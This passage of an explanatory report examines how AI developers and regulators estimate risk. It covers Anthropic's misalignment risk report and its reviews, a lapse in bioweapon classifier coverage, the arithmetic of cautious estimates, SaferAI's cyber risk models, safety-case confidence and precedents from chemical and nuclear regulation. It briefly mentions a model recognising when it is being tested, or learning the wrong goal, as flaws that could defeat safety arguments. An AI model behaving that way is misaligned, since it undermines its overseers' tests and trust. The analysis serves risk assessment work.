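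He would lean towards "medium" himself. He accepts that catastrophe in the near term is unlikely, but he had expected better arguments and became slightly less confident after reading them. His main objection is to Anthropic's list of eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, because showing that a developer has dealt with the dangers it thought of is weak evidence about the ones it missed. The list would be more convincing if somebody else had drawn it up after Anthropic designed its safeguards.

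Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree partly about what to count. Anthropic excluded honest mistakes and sloppy work by its models, while Mowshowitz thinks the assessment should include harm a model causes incidentally while pursuing another goal. "Medium" has no definition either, so he and Anthropic could estimate similar probabilities and still choose different words.

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could check whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but they had little way to find evidence that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. METR's November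 review of the automated research section drew on much more internal data.

### The eleven-month gap

In August, Anthropic also revised one of its February ratings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic did not know this when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It now thinks the risk in February was "low".

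A small gap in coverage can matter a great deal when a safeguard is otherwise good. Suppose classifiers stop 99% of the dangerous requests they screen, but 2% of all requests never pass through them. If dangerous requests are equally common among screened and unscreened requests, the share that gets through is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%, which is three times what the developer believes. The increase would be smaller if contractors are less likely than the general public to want a weapon, as they may be.

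Even a careful assessor might have had to revise the original rating. Suppose an assessor had allowed a 10% chance of such a gap. They would have expected 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3%, or 1.2%, of dangerous requests to get through, and would rightly have raised this to 3% on discovering the gap. But their 95% upper bound would have been 3% both before and after the discovery. If Anthropic had published both figures, readers could have seen whether it had allowed for safeguards failing unnoticed. Mowshowitz thinks the revision suggests there may be other errors and makes "very low" harder to believe elsewhere.

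### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make a yes-or-no judgment about the remaining risk. OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, and Google DeepMind decides whether to approve a safety case. A yes means the company believes the risk is below some limit. That resembles an upper bound, but neither company attaches a probability to the limit or says how confident it has to be that the risk is below it.

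Anthropic's ratings are vague too, but they have more than two levels, so outsiders could see that it rated misalignment risk higher in August than in February. Anthropic kept developing and releasing models during that time, so a yes-or-no rating of whether to proceed would presumably have been yes both times.

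## How do risk models and safety cases combine estimates with cautious assumptions?

In its misalignment argument, Anthropic multiplies three factors that it described in words. A quantitative risk model uses numbers instead. It divides a harmful event into steps, such as how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does, and multiplies the values. An analyst who is unsure about a step can enter either a best guess or a cautious assumption. Either can be reasonable for a single step, but over five steps the choice can change the total more than a thousandfold.

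### Five cautious inputs

A hypothetical model estimates the yearly damage from one kind of cyberattack by multiplying five factors. Their medians are 10 attackers, 100 attempts per attacker, a 10% chance of getting into the target's network, a 10% chance of completing the attack once inside, and $1 million of damage per completed attack. The product of these medians is $10 million a year. The five factors are independent, and the analyst's uncertainty about each is lognormal, with a 95th percentile three times the median.

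To be careful, the analyst sets every factor at its 95th percentile: 30 attackers, 300 attempts, 30%, 30% and $3 million. The total is now $2.43 billion, or 243 times the median. The true figure would exceed this total only about once in 8,500 cases, even though each input has a 5% chance of being too low.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes this easy to check. If σ is the spread of each factor's logarithm:

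Distance of the cautious total above the median = 5 × 1.645σ ≈ 8.22σ

Spread of the total = √5 × σ ≈ 2.24σ

8.22σ / 2.24σ ≈ 3.68 standard deviations

On a bell curve, about 0.012% of the probability lies beyond that point. High and low errors partly cancel, so the spread grows with the square root of the number of factors, while the total margin added for caution grows in direct proportion to that number. The true figure exceeds the cautious total once in 100 cases with two factors and once in 10 million with ten.

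| Method | Yearly damage | Chance that the true figure is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Every factor at its most-likely value | $1.1 million | 93% |
| Every factor at its median | $10 million | 50% |
| Every factor at its expected value | $31 million | 23% |
| 95th percentile of the total | $117 million | 5% |
| Every factor at its 95th percentile | $2.43 billion | 0.012% |

An analyst who wanted the real 95th percentile of the total would have to set each factor at about its 77th percentile.

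Multiplying most-likely values causes the opposite error. Each factor's most-likely value is 64% of its median, but the product of five such values is only 11% of the median total and a twenty-eighth of the expected total. For lognormal factors, this product is the most likely total, but it is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

Expected values are the safest estimates to multiply because, if the factors are independent, the product of their means equals the mean of their product, whatever the shape of the distributions. This is not generally true of medians, most-likely values or percentiles.

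### When the steps are linked

Errors in the estimates tend to cancel out only if they are independent, but errors about different steps of an attack often have a common cause. For example, if AI is better at hacking than the analyst thinks, the analyst may underestimate how many people will attack, how often they will try, how easily they will get in and how much damage they will do.

If the logarithms of every pair of factors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the expected damage rises from $31 million to $284 million, and the 95th percentile rises from $117 million to about $700 million. The damage would exceed $2.43 billion, the result of setting every factor at its 95th percentile, about once in 60 cases instead of once in 8,500. If the factors moved together perfectly, it would exceed $2.43 billion once in 20 cases, so that figure would be exactly the 95th percentile of the damage.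 An analyst who doesn't know how strongly the factors are linked therefore can't tell how cautious such an estimate is.

Links between a model's inputs can also reduce the uncertainty in its result. For example, a wave of attacks may lead companies to improve their defences, so that successes fall as attempts rise. An analyst who ignores this link will make the range of estimates too wide.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such links. An analyst can include the common cause in the model, for instance by estimating every step separately for weak and strong AI. The analyst can also join the distributions with a mathematical function called a copula, but must then estimate the strength of each link, usually with little data.

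### Mixing caution and optimism

If every input in a chain of estimates is cautious, the result at least errs in a known direction, toward overstating the risk. Many real chains mix cautious and optimistic inputs, often because different people supplied them, so the direction of the error is unclear.

In the example, setting three factors at their 95th percentiles and two at their 5th gives $30 million, almost exactly the expected value. Setting two high and three low gives $3.3 million. The analyst is about 77% sure that the true value is below the first figure and 77% sure that it is above the second. Describing either figure as "based on conservative assumptions" would be accurate for some of the inputs, but readers could not tell from it how conservative the total is.

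Mixing estimates with cautious assumptions also makes it harder to learn from new evidence. If a study shows that one cautious input was far too high, the analyst should lower the total, unless that input was offsetting an optimistic one elsewhere. The analyst has to check the whole chain of inputs to find out.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored companies' frameworks, has published one of the most detailed attempts to quantify AI risk, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

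To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divided it into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. Because an attacker has to succeed at every stage, they estimated the chance of passing each stage given success at the one before, and multiplied the results.

In one scenario, gangs of about ten people break into small companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The most-likely inputs without AI were 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, for a total of $102 million a year. Almost all of these inputs were very uncertain; the number of gangs, for example, could be anywhere from 1 to 40. The total would be about $29,000 a year with every input at its 5th percentile and about $16 billion with every input at its 95th.

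To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered what would happen if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. For each input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this way of asking is meant to reduce overconfidence.

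People who give a best guess tend to give the most-likely value, which is a bad number to multiply, as the five-factor example showed. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a distribution to each expert's best guess and range. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which many times over picked a random value for every input and multiplied the values together. Each round used a single expert's distributions, so an expert who gave high numbers throughout produced some very high results. This preserves the link between inputs that comes from an expert's tendency to guess high or low, but the model otherwise treats each expert's errors on different inputs as independent.

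Nine human experts could cover only the ransomware scenario, which required 50 estimates from each of them per round. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. They also ran the ransomware scenario with the simulated experts, and the detailed figures they published for it come from that run.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most-likely value | 95th percentile |
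|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every test problem | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

AI models have improved so much since then that the second row is probably closer to the situation in late 2026. Both rows show average yearly damage, so the $1.75 billion is an upper bound on the average, and the damage in one bad year could be higher.

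With the published inputs for the models of late 2025, setting every input at its 95th percentile would give about $45 billion a year, some 25 times the 95th percentile from the simulation. Multiplying the most-likely inputs would give about $260 million, two and a half times the most-likely total. The second figure is too high in this case because several of the success probabilities have a long tail towards low values. For example, the most-likely chance of getting into a network was 66%, but the range ran from 18% to 93%.

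### How much the ranges matter

The nine human experts expected AI to increase ransomware damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. They disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower. The human estimates also had a much longer upper tail, which put the expected value above the middle half of the distribution.

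The width of a range can change the result even when the best guess stays the same. In two of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that clumsy AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to the experts giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline without AI.

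Narrowing the ranges of a risk model's inputs can greatly reduce its expected risk, even if the medians stay the same. If a lognormal input's 95th percentile falls from five times its median to twice its median, its expected value falls by about a third. If four such independent inputs are multiplied together, their expected product falls by almost 80%. Someone comparing two risk models should therefore check whether a lower estimate reflects lower risk or only an analyst's greater confidence.

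It is also unclear how well the experts judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's would usually have reason to give a wide range. Some of the nine did, but for others the width of the range had almost no relationship to how far their guess was from the rest. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

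The models also combine cautious and optimistic assumptions. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI, without safeguards, and that defenders do not adapt in response. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage. But the models leave out completely new kinds of attack, and Murray and colleagues doubt that experts' ranges fully account for rare, extremely costly attacks. Both of these lower the estimate. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 95th percentile is an upper bound only if the model's assumptions are true. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet, and consider them more useful for comparing risks and deciding where to add defences.

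Analysts could instead ask experts to estimate the total damage directly. The experts could then allow for effects that the chain omits, such as profitable attacks attracting imitators. But they might imagine different attacks, and it would be hard to find out why their totals disagreed. With a chain, a critic can dispute a specific input. Analysts could also use both methods and compare the totals, since a large gap would suggest that the chain omits something important.

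*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes the same method for biological attacks, multiplying distributions for each step. These estimates depend even more on expert judgement, because biologists have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened, whereas cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incidents. Simulation cannot make up for the missing evidence, because it only calculates what the experts' beliefs imply.

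### The risk claimed and the confidence in the claim

A risk model produces a range of figures, while a safety case argues for one conclusion, usually that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example that defines an unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer has to argue that the risk is lower than that and explain how confident it is in each step. If the argument is not convincing, decision-makers should assume that the system is unsafe.

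A safety case can include cautious assumptions as safety margins. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training with 10% of the original run's computing power. If the model improves by more than that, the developer needs a new safety case.

The risk and the confidence are separate numbers, although both are probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to illustrate the difference. If a forecaster predicts sunshine, and past records show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, not how much of the day will be sunny.

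A developer can often be more confident in a safety claim if it makes the claim weaker. It might be only 60% confident that its model "does not pose any cyber risk", but 95% confident that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 1%. The weaker claim is more useful because the developer has stated both a limit and its confidence in that limit, as a proper upper bound requires. Most safety cases so far make a yes-or-no claim without stating how likely it is to be wrong.

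### What a small doubt can do

Suppose a developer is 99% confident that the probability of a catastrophe over some period is below 1 in 10,000. The overall probability could still be about 1 in 100, because the developer hasn't said how likely a catastrophe is in the remaining 1% of cases. A board member who hears the developer's claim may nevertheless conclude that the overall probability is roughly 1 in 10,000.

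Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues, who study the reliability of software, worked out the general case. Let the confidence be 1 − x and the claimed limit be y. The worst beliefs that fit the statement are that the probability of failure is exactly y if the claim is true, and that failure is certain if the claim is false. The overall probability of failure is then:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

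With x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001, the result is 0.0101, or about 1 in 100, and nearly all of it comes from x, the developer's doubt about its claim. If the developer strengthened its claim from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million without becoming more confident, the result would still be about 1 in 100. To guarantee an overall probability of 1 in 10,000, the developer could show with 99.995% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 20,000. To meet the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer would need to reduce its doubt to less than 1 in 10 million.

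The obvious reply is that a flawed argument rarely means certain disaster. A model that is more dangerous than its developer believes may still never meet a capable attacker, or another safeguard may stop the attack. If the probability of catastrophe in the doubtful case is z rather than 1, the calculation takes the same form as the earlier one for doubts about Anthropic's misalignment argument:

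(1 − x) × y + x × z

With z = 5%, the total is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 6 in 10,000. This is much lower than 1 in 100 but six times what the developer claimed. This formula gives an expected value, while the worst-case formula gives an upper bound on the overall probability.

| Risk if the claim is false | Overall probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100% | 101 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 6 in 10,000 |
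| 0.1% | 1.1 in 10,000 |

The reply is only as strong as the evidence for z. A developer cannot justify a low value for z with the same tests that support its main claim, because z describes the situation in which those tests were misleading. The developer needs evidence that would still hold in that situation, such as a separate safeguard or a record of safe use in similar conditions.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* applies the same reasoning to scientific estimates of very small risks. A calculated risk of 1 in a billion holds only if the calculation is right. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic, the main uncertainty is how large the risk is in that case. If it is 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

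The risk may still be small even if the argument for a small estimate fails. An assessor should then go back to what they would have believed without the argument, which may itself be reassuring. An engineer who finds an error in the calculations for a footbridge still knows that most footbridges stand. A new kind of AI model has few comparable cases, so z is harder to estimate and more of the total depends on judgement.

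Adding a second, different argument to a safety case can reduce doubt about its conclusion. If each argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that would invalidate both, such as a model recognising when it is being tested, the chance that both are wrong is at least 1 in 1,000.

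### Putting numbers on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the confidence in one part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the argument that a company could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depends on noticing the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five and shutting down the model within one. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers build an argument, look for objections to it and estimate the remaining doubt.

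The argument had seven components, counting the assumptions that connect its claims to the evidence. Each component was assigned an illustrative confidence, the lowest being 60%. Multiplying the seven confidences gave an overall confidence of about 20%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each component instead. These came to more than 100%, so the overall confidence under this method was zero.

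To reach 95% overall, each of the seven components would need a confidence of about 99.3%:

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, especially for claims about the future. A full safety case is also much longer. If ten such parts all had to hold and were independent, an overall confidence of 95% in each would give only about 60% confidence in the whole. Even 95% confidence in the whole would be weak for a catastrophic risk, since by the x + y − xy formula the overall probability of failure could still be 1 in 20.

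Multiplying confidences can be too cautious for the same reason that multiplying 95th percentiles can be, but here links between the components can raise the overall confidence. A company with a good security team will probably be good at both noticing attacks and shutting down its model, so doubts about the two overlap. If seven components each have a confidence of 99.3%, the overall confidence lies between about 95%, if no two ever fail together, and 99.3%, if they all fail together. Lower confidences give a much wider range. For the illustrative figures, it runs from zero to 60%, which is almost useless to someone deciding whether to release a model.

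With this method, the calculated confidence may also fall when a developer improves an argument by splitting one vague claim into five precise ones, because this adds more terms to multiply. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but the correction is subjective. The method's creators, Bloomfield and Rushby, advise against taking the overall figure literally and recommend using it to compare arguments or find the weakest step.

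Many practitioners are sceptical of expressing confidence in a safety case as a number. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of the practice and only one had a positive opinion. Some doubted that anyone can reduce mixed evidence to a single number. Barrett and colleagues still found estimating the numbers useful, because it led to improvements in the safety case. They suggest first investigating the objections that would change the overall confidence most, are most likely to be right and take the least work to investigate.

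The safety case also has a problem that better arithmetic would not solve. It relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack after release, because nobody can test a model for attacks that do not exist yet. To judge how much the flaws in a monitoring system matter, assessors have to estimate how likely and how damaging the attacks it misses would be. But the developer introduced monitoring because it could not make those estimates.

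### The safety engineers' criticism

Engineers from older industries object to how AI researchers use safety cases, as well as to the numbers. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the practice that made it useful.

Feakins and colleagues complain that most AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. A developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous behaviour and, if it finds none, argues that the model is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to begin before training and continue until the model is retired. These cases would include, for example, how the developer chose the training data and who watches for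 problems after release.

Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards too narrow. Many AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, which some define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They point out that a single flaw, such as a model learning the wrong goal, could cause harm both below and above that threshold. It would be odd to treat the flaw as a hazard only when the expected damage reaches a billion dollars.

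Their other concern is "paper safety", in which a company produces a document to justify a decision it has already made. Seeking out objections helps to prevent this, especially if outsiders do it. Barrett and colleagues also recommend bringing in outsiders to raise objections, and describe an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

Feakins and colleagues expect many numerical methods from other industries to work poorly for AI, and note that even a negligible chance of human extinction would make the calculated risk seem infinite. They do not offer a better calculation, and instead prefer the British rule that a developer may stop reducing a risk once the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The developer then documents the remaining risk, and a named person decides whether to accept it. This avoids putting a value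 on extinction, but somebody still has to estimate how much the next safeguard would improve safety.

Touzet and colleagues think a risk model should supply that kind of estimate. In their view, a safety case cannot replace a risk model because it is not designed to cover every route to harm or to estimate how likely each one is. The developer would model the risk and use the result as evidence in the safety case. Confidence in the safety case would have to allow for errors in the model. If a simulation puts the risk below a limit with 95% confidence, but the developer is only 80% sure that the model includes everything important, the simulation supports an overall confidence of only 76%.

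The earlier formula also supports the engineers' advice to work on safety throughout a model's life. With a claimed risk of 1 in 10,000, a 1% chance that the claim is false, and a 5% risk if it is, the total was 6 in 10,000. Better tests that lowered the claimed risk tenfold but left the chance of a false claim unchanged would reduce the total only to about 5 in 10,000. Safer training and a tested shutdown plan would reduce the total to 2 in 10,000 if they cut the risk under a false claim from 5% to 1%.

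## How have regulators in other fields used central estimates and worst cases?

US regulators of chemicals, nuclear power and public projects argued about estimates and worst cases decades before AI developers did. In each field, an early rule favoured cautious or worst-case figures, critics attacked it, and a later rule called for more realistic ones.

### Cancer risks from chemicals

To estimate how many cancers a chemical causes, toxicologists usually have to rely on studies of rats or mice given very high doses. Several mathematical curves may fit the results about equally well but imply very different risks at the low doses people encounter. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told its staff to assume, unless they had good evidence otherwise, that at low doses the risk falls only in proportion to the dose. EPA (1986) called the result a "plausible upper limit" and warned that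 the true risk "may be as low as zero". Staff had to state that whole range, but they did not have to give a most likely figure because there was no established way to calculate one.

The officials who decided what to regulate usually saw only the upper limit. Nichols and Zeckhauser complained in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that few of these officials realised how many cautious choices had gone into it. The table lists some of the paper's examples.

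| Step | What EPA did | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Used early figures for benzene from one kind of chemical plant | About 5 times the final figure |
| Weather | Used Pittsburgh's weather for all those plants | More than 50% too high on average, according to the industry |
| From mouse to human | Scaled doses by surface area, not weight | About 13 times higher |
| Fitting the curve | Took the steepest slope compatible with the data at 95% confidence | Usually 2 to 3 times higher |
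| Low doses | Assumed risk proportional to dose | Often hundreds or thousands of times higher than other curves |

These factors multiply, as in the cyberattack example. For a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts who considered two options at each of three steps got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected most to how this affected priorities. In 1985 EPA was deciding whether to cut the lead in petrol, which it thought might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart disease and strokes. Critics warned that petrol with less lead would contain more benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the benzene risk to the whole population from data on workers who breathed more than 1,000 times as much of it as the public. For lead, it had counted only harms observed near current levels of exposure, and its figure for deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because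 the best data were about them. Comparing the two figures therefore meant comparing an upper bound with something close to a lower bound.

EPA tightened the lead limit anyway. Even its cautious estimate was that benzene from petrol stations would cause fewer than four cancers a year, and further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene too. But if the two risks had been closer in size, the comparison could have led to the wrong decision.

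Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended using expected values instead. A society that especially fears cancer could still spend more to prevent it, but they wanted officials to make that choice openly rather than through an inflated estimate.

In 1989, Finkel replied in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* that the estimates were often less cautious than they looked. Assessors commonly left out indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower. They also treated people as equally susceptible, although people vary more than laboratory rats do. One research group looked at about two dozen substances with reasonably good data on cancer in both animals and people, and found that the cautious methods predicted the human results fairly well on average.

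He also argued that an estimate can be sensible even if it is probably too high. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 units, but only about one home in five had more than that. A guess of 10 for a random house would therefore be too high about four times out of five, even though 10 is the expected value.

Finkel's best evidence concerned methylene chloride, a solvent that manufacturers used to decaffeinate coffee. EPA had lowered by a factor of nine its estimate of how strongly the chemical causes cancer. Government scientists then worked out the full range of uncertainty and found that a true 95th-percentile upper bound would have been 1.5 times the old estimate, and therefore more than 13 times the new one. All the revisions EPA had proposed by then were downward, usually by a factor of about ten.

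Lower figures helped companies that made or emitted the chemicals, while upper bounds helped campaigners and people with unusually high exposure. A physician working for industry argued that EPA's benzene estimate was ten times too high, and two of EPA's own analysts thought it was four times too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar, a chemical used on apples, could give cancer to as many as 5,300 of the 22 million preschool children in the United States. That is about 1 in 4,200, but for the 5% of children who ate the most treated food, the risk approached 1 in 1,000. Finkel doubted that a central estimate would have calmed the public, since 530 cancers in children might be no more acceptable than 5,300.

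Both sides wanted assessors to publish a range of estimates and how likely each one was, but they disagreed about which figure regulators should act on. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the expected value, while Finkel wanted them to choose a degree of caution openly in each case. He pointed out that using a "best estimate" also involves a value judgement, because it means treating overestimates and underestimates of risk as equally bad.

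In 1996 Congress adopted the part they agreed on, for drinking water. Ten years earlier it had ordered EPA to regulate 83 contaminants within three years and at least 25 more every three years after that. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), this schedule proved unworkable, and Congress replaced it with a process that gives priority to contaminants according to their risk. Under the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations*, EPA must now publish several things with each new rule, as far as practicable:

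- the expected risk or central estimate for each affected population
- each appropriate upper or lower bound
- each significant uncertainty, and the studies that would help resolve it
- the peer-reviewed studies that support its estimates and those that do not

Congress still requires EPA to set a health goal for each contaminant with "an adequate margin of safety", and a legal limit as close to that goal as is feasible. EPA may set a looser limit if the benefits of the feasible one would not justify its costs. The caution is now in the goal, where people can see it and argue about it, so the published estimates can be realistic.

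Small water companies probably gained the most from the change. Congress found in *Public Law 104-182* (1996) that the existing requirements exceeded the financial and technical capacity of many of them. The dispute over whether risk experts were overcautious continued. In *Who's Exaggerating?* (1996), Finkel, by then a senior official at the US workplace safety agency, still argued that Congress might be wrong to think they were.

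### The 1982 reactor study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know how far from cities utilities should build reactors, so it asked Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, to calculate the consequences of severe accidents at 91 sites. *Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development* (Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues, 1982) assumed that every site had the same standard reactor and that a release of radioactive material had already happened. It then compared how much population, weather and evacuation speed affected the consequences. People often call the study CRAC-II, after its computer program.

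On 1 November 1982, before Sandia published the report, the Washington Post printed the worst results for each plant. At Indian Point, north of New York City, a meltdown could cause 50,000 early deaths from radiation sickness.

The NRC replied nine days later with the probabilities. *Description of Risk and Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study* (NRC, 1982) multiplies the probabilities of four steps for a typical site.

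| Event | Chance, given the event before | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor core melts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A very large release follows | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least one person dies soon afterwards | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| Weather and population combine in the worst way | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Newspapers reported only the peak figures, and some of the computer output the NRC presented shows how unrepresentative those were. For Allens Creek, a proposed site in Texas, there was an 89% chance that even a very large release would cause no early deaths. The average was 31 deaths and the peak was about 7,400.

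The Post also misread a column about money, reporting that the worst accident at one Indian Point reactor would do about $300 billion of damage. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Comments on Washington Post/Wire Service Reports* (1982), that number was an intermediate step in calculating the expected cost of accidents over the plant's remaining 34 years. Multiplying it by the yearly chance of the accident, 1 in 100,000, gives an expected cost of $3 million. If the calculation weighted all 34 years equally, an average accident of this kind would cost about $9 billion. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, later repeated the mistake when it reprinted the table with that column headed "Property Damage", and it gave some estimates three to four times higher than Sandia's.

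Sandia had left the peak figures out of its report because it thought they had "no practical significance", and the Post took them from raw computer output. This made it easy to accuse the NRC of hiding the worst case, though the NRC had sent a Senate committee a similar range in 1980. The top of that range was 50,000 early deaths, with a stated probability of 1 in a billion per reactor per year. After the story appeared, the NRC asked people who held copies of the raw output to file them with a notice explaining that the information was preliminary.

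The NRC's reply was right about the peak but gave the public little idea of the risk from the whole industry. If 100 reactors ran for 40 years at the probabilities in the table, there would be about a 4 in a million chance of the worst outcome at any of them, a 4% chance of at least one very large release, and a one in three chance of at least one core melt. The NRC admitted that the exact probability of the worst case was "quite uncertain", so these figures are uncertain too.

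The peak figures helped opponents of nuclear power, while plant owners benefited from the probabilities and from the NRC's view that Sandia's assumptions about releases were too cautious. The NRC expected better information the following year and thought it reasonable to postpone new siting rules until then.

The threat of terrorism later strengthened the critics' argument, because attackers could disable several safety systems at once and wait for the wind to blow towards the city. The NRC's table would not apply to such an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Impacts of a Terrorist Attack at Indian Point Nuclear Power Plant* reports that an NRC official had called the accident less likely than a jumbo jet crashing into a football stadium during the Super Bowl. That comparison was much less reassuring after the attacks of September 2001. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated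 that an attack could cause up to 44,000 near-term deaths or up to 518,000 later deaths from cancer, depending on the weather.

### From fixed caution to best estimates

Nuclear engineers have to show that emergency cooling would stop a reactor's fuel from overheating if a large pipe broke. Rules from 1974 required them to use a set of cautious assumptions, including that the fuel would give off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard figure. A design passed if the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel stayed below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

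This was simple to check, but nobody could tell from the result how hot the tubes would really get. Experiments over the next decade indicated that the prescribed assumptions greatly overstated the temperature. In 1988 the NRC began allowing plant owners to use realistic assumptions if they also worked out the uncertainty and showed a high probability, in practice 95%, of staying below the limit. Owners could still use the old method.

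A common way to do this is to run a simulation 59 times, choosing the uncertain inputs at random each time. If every run stays below the limit, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible outcomes are below it too. The reasoning is the same as for the rule of three in AI tests. But the simulation may leave out something important. The old cautious assumptions gave some protection against such omissions, although nobody had chosen them for that purpose.

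Plant owners gained most from the change, because they could use the newly discovered margin to run some reactors at higher power. The NRC got a better idea of how large the margin was. If the simulations were wrong, people living near the plants would have less protection than before.

The NRC eventually replaced the 1982 accident figures as well. In 2012 it published the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, which examined the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and the Surry plant in Virginia. Its analysts simulated how each accident would develop, including what operators would do and how people would evacuate, rather than starting from an assumed release.

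| Average early deaths | 1982 study, after a very large release | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | 92 | Essentially zero |
| Surry | 45 | Essentially zero |

Much of the difference is due to better modelling of the physics. In the new simulations, radioactive material escaped later and in much smaller amounts. Aldrich and colleagues had already found that a release one tenth as large would cause only about a hundredth as many early deaths.

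But the two studies also covered different accidents. In 2012 the NRC mostly excluded accidents with a probability below 1 in a million per reactor per year, or 1 in 10 million if radioactive material would bypass the containment building. Its results are realistic estimates for the accidents it included, but not an upper bound on the harm a reactor could cause. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 supports both points. Three reactors with the same type of containment as Peach Bottom melted down, and nobody died of radiation sickness. However, one tsunami had disabled the safety systems of all three, showing that a single cause can defeat several protections.

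### The worst-case analysis rule

US federal agencies have to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. From 1979, a regulation of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, required agencies to write a worst-case analysis when important information was missing and was either impossible or exorbitantly expensive to obtain. They also had to indicate how probable the worst case was.

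Courts enforced this requirement strictly. In 1983 one appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker losing its whole cargo in Galveston Bay, Texas. Another court required the Bureau of Land Management to analyse the possibility that the herbicides it sprayed on forests cause cancer, even though EPA had approved them.

The rule had two flaws. An opponent could always imagine a worse case than the one an agency described, so the agency could never be sure it had done enough. The agency also had to give a probability exactly when it lacked the information to calculate one.

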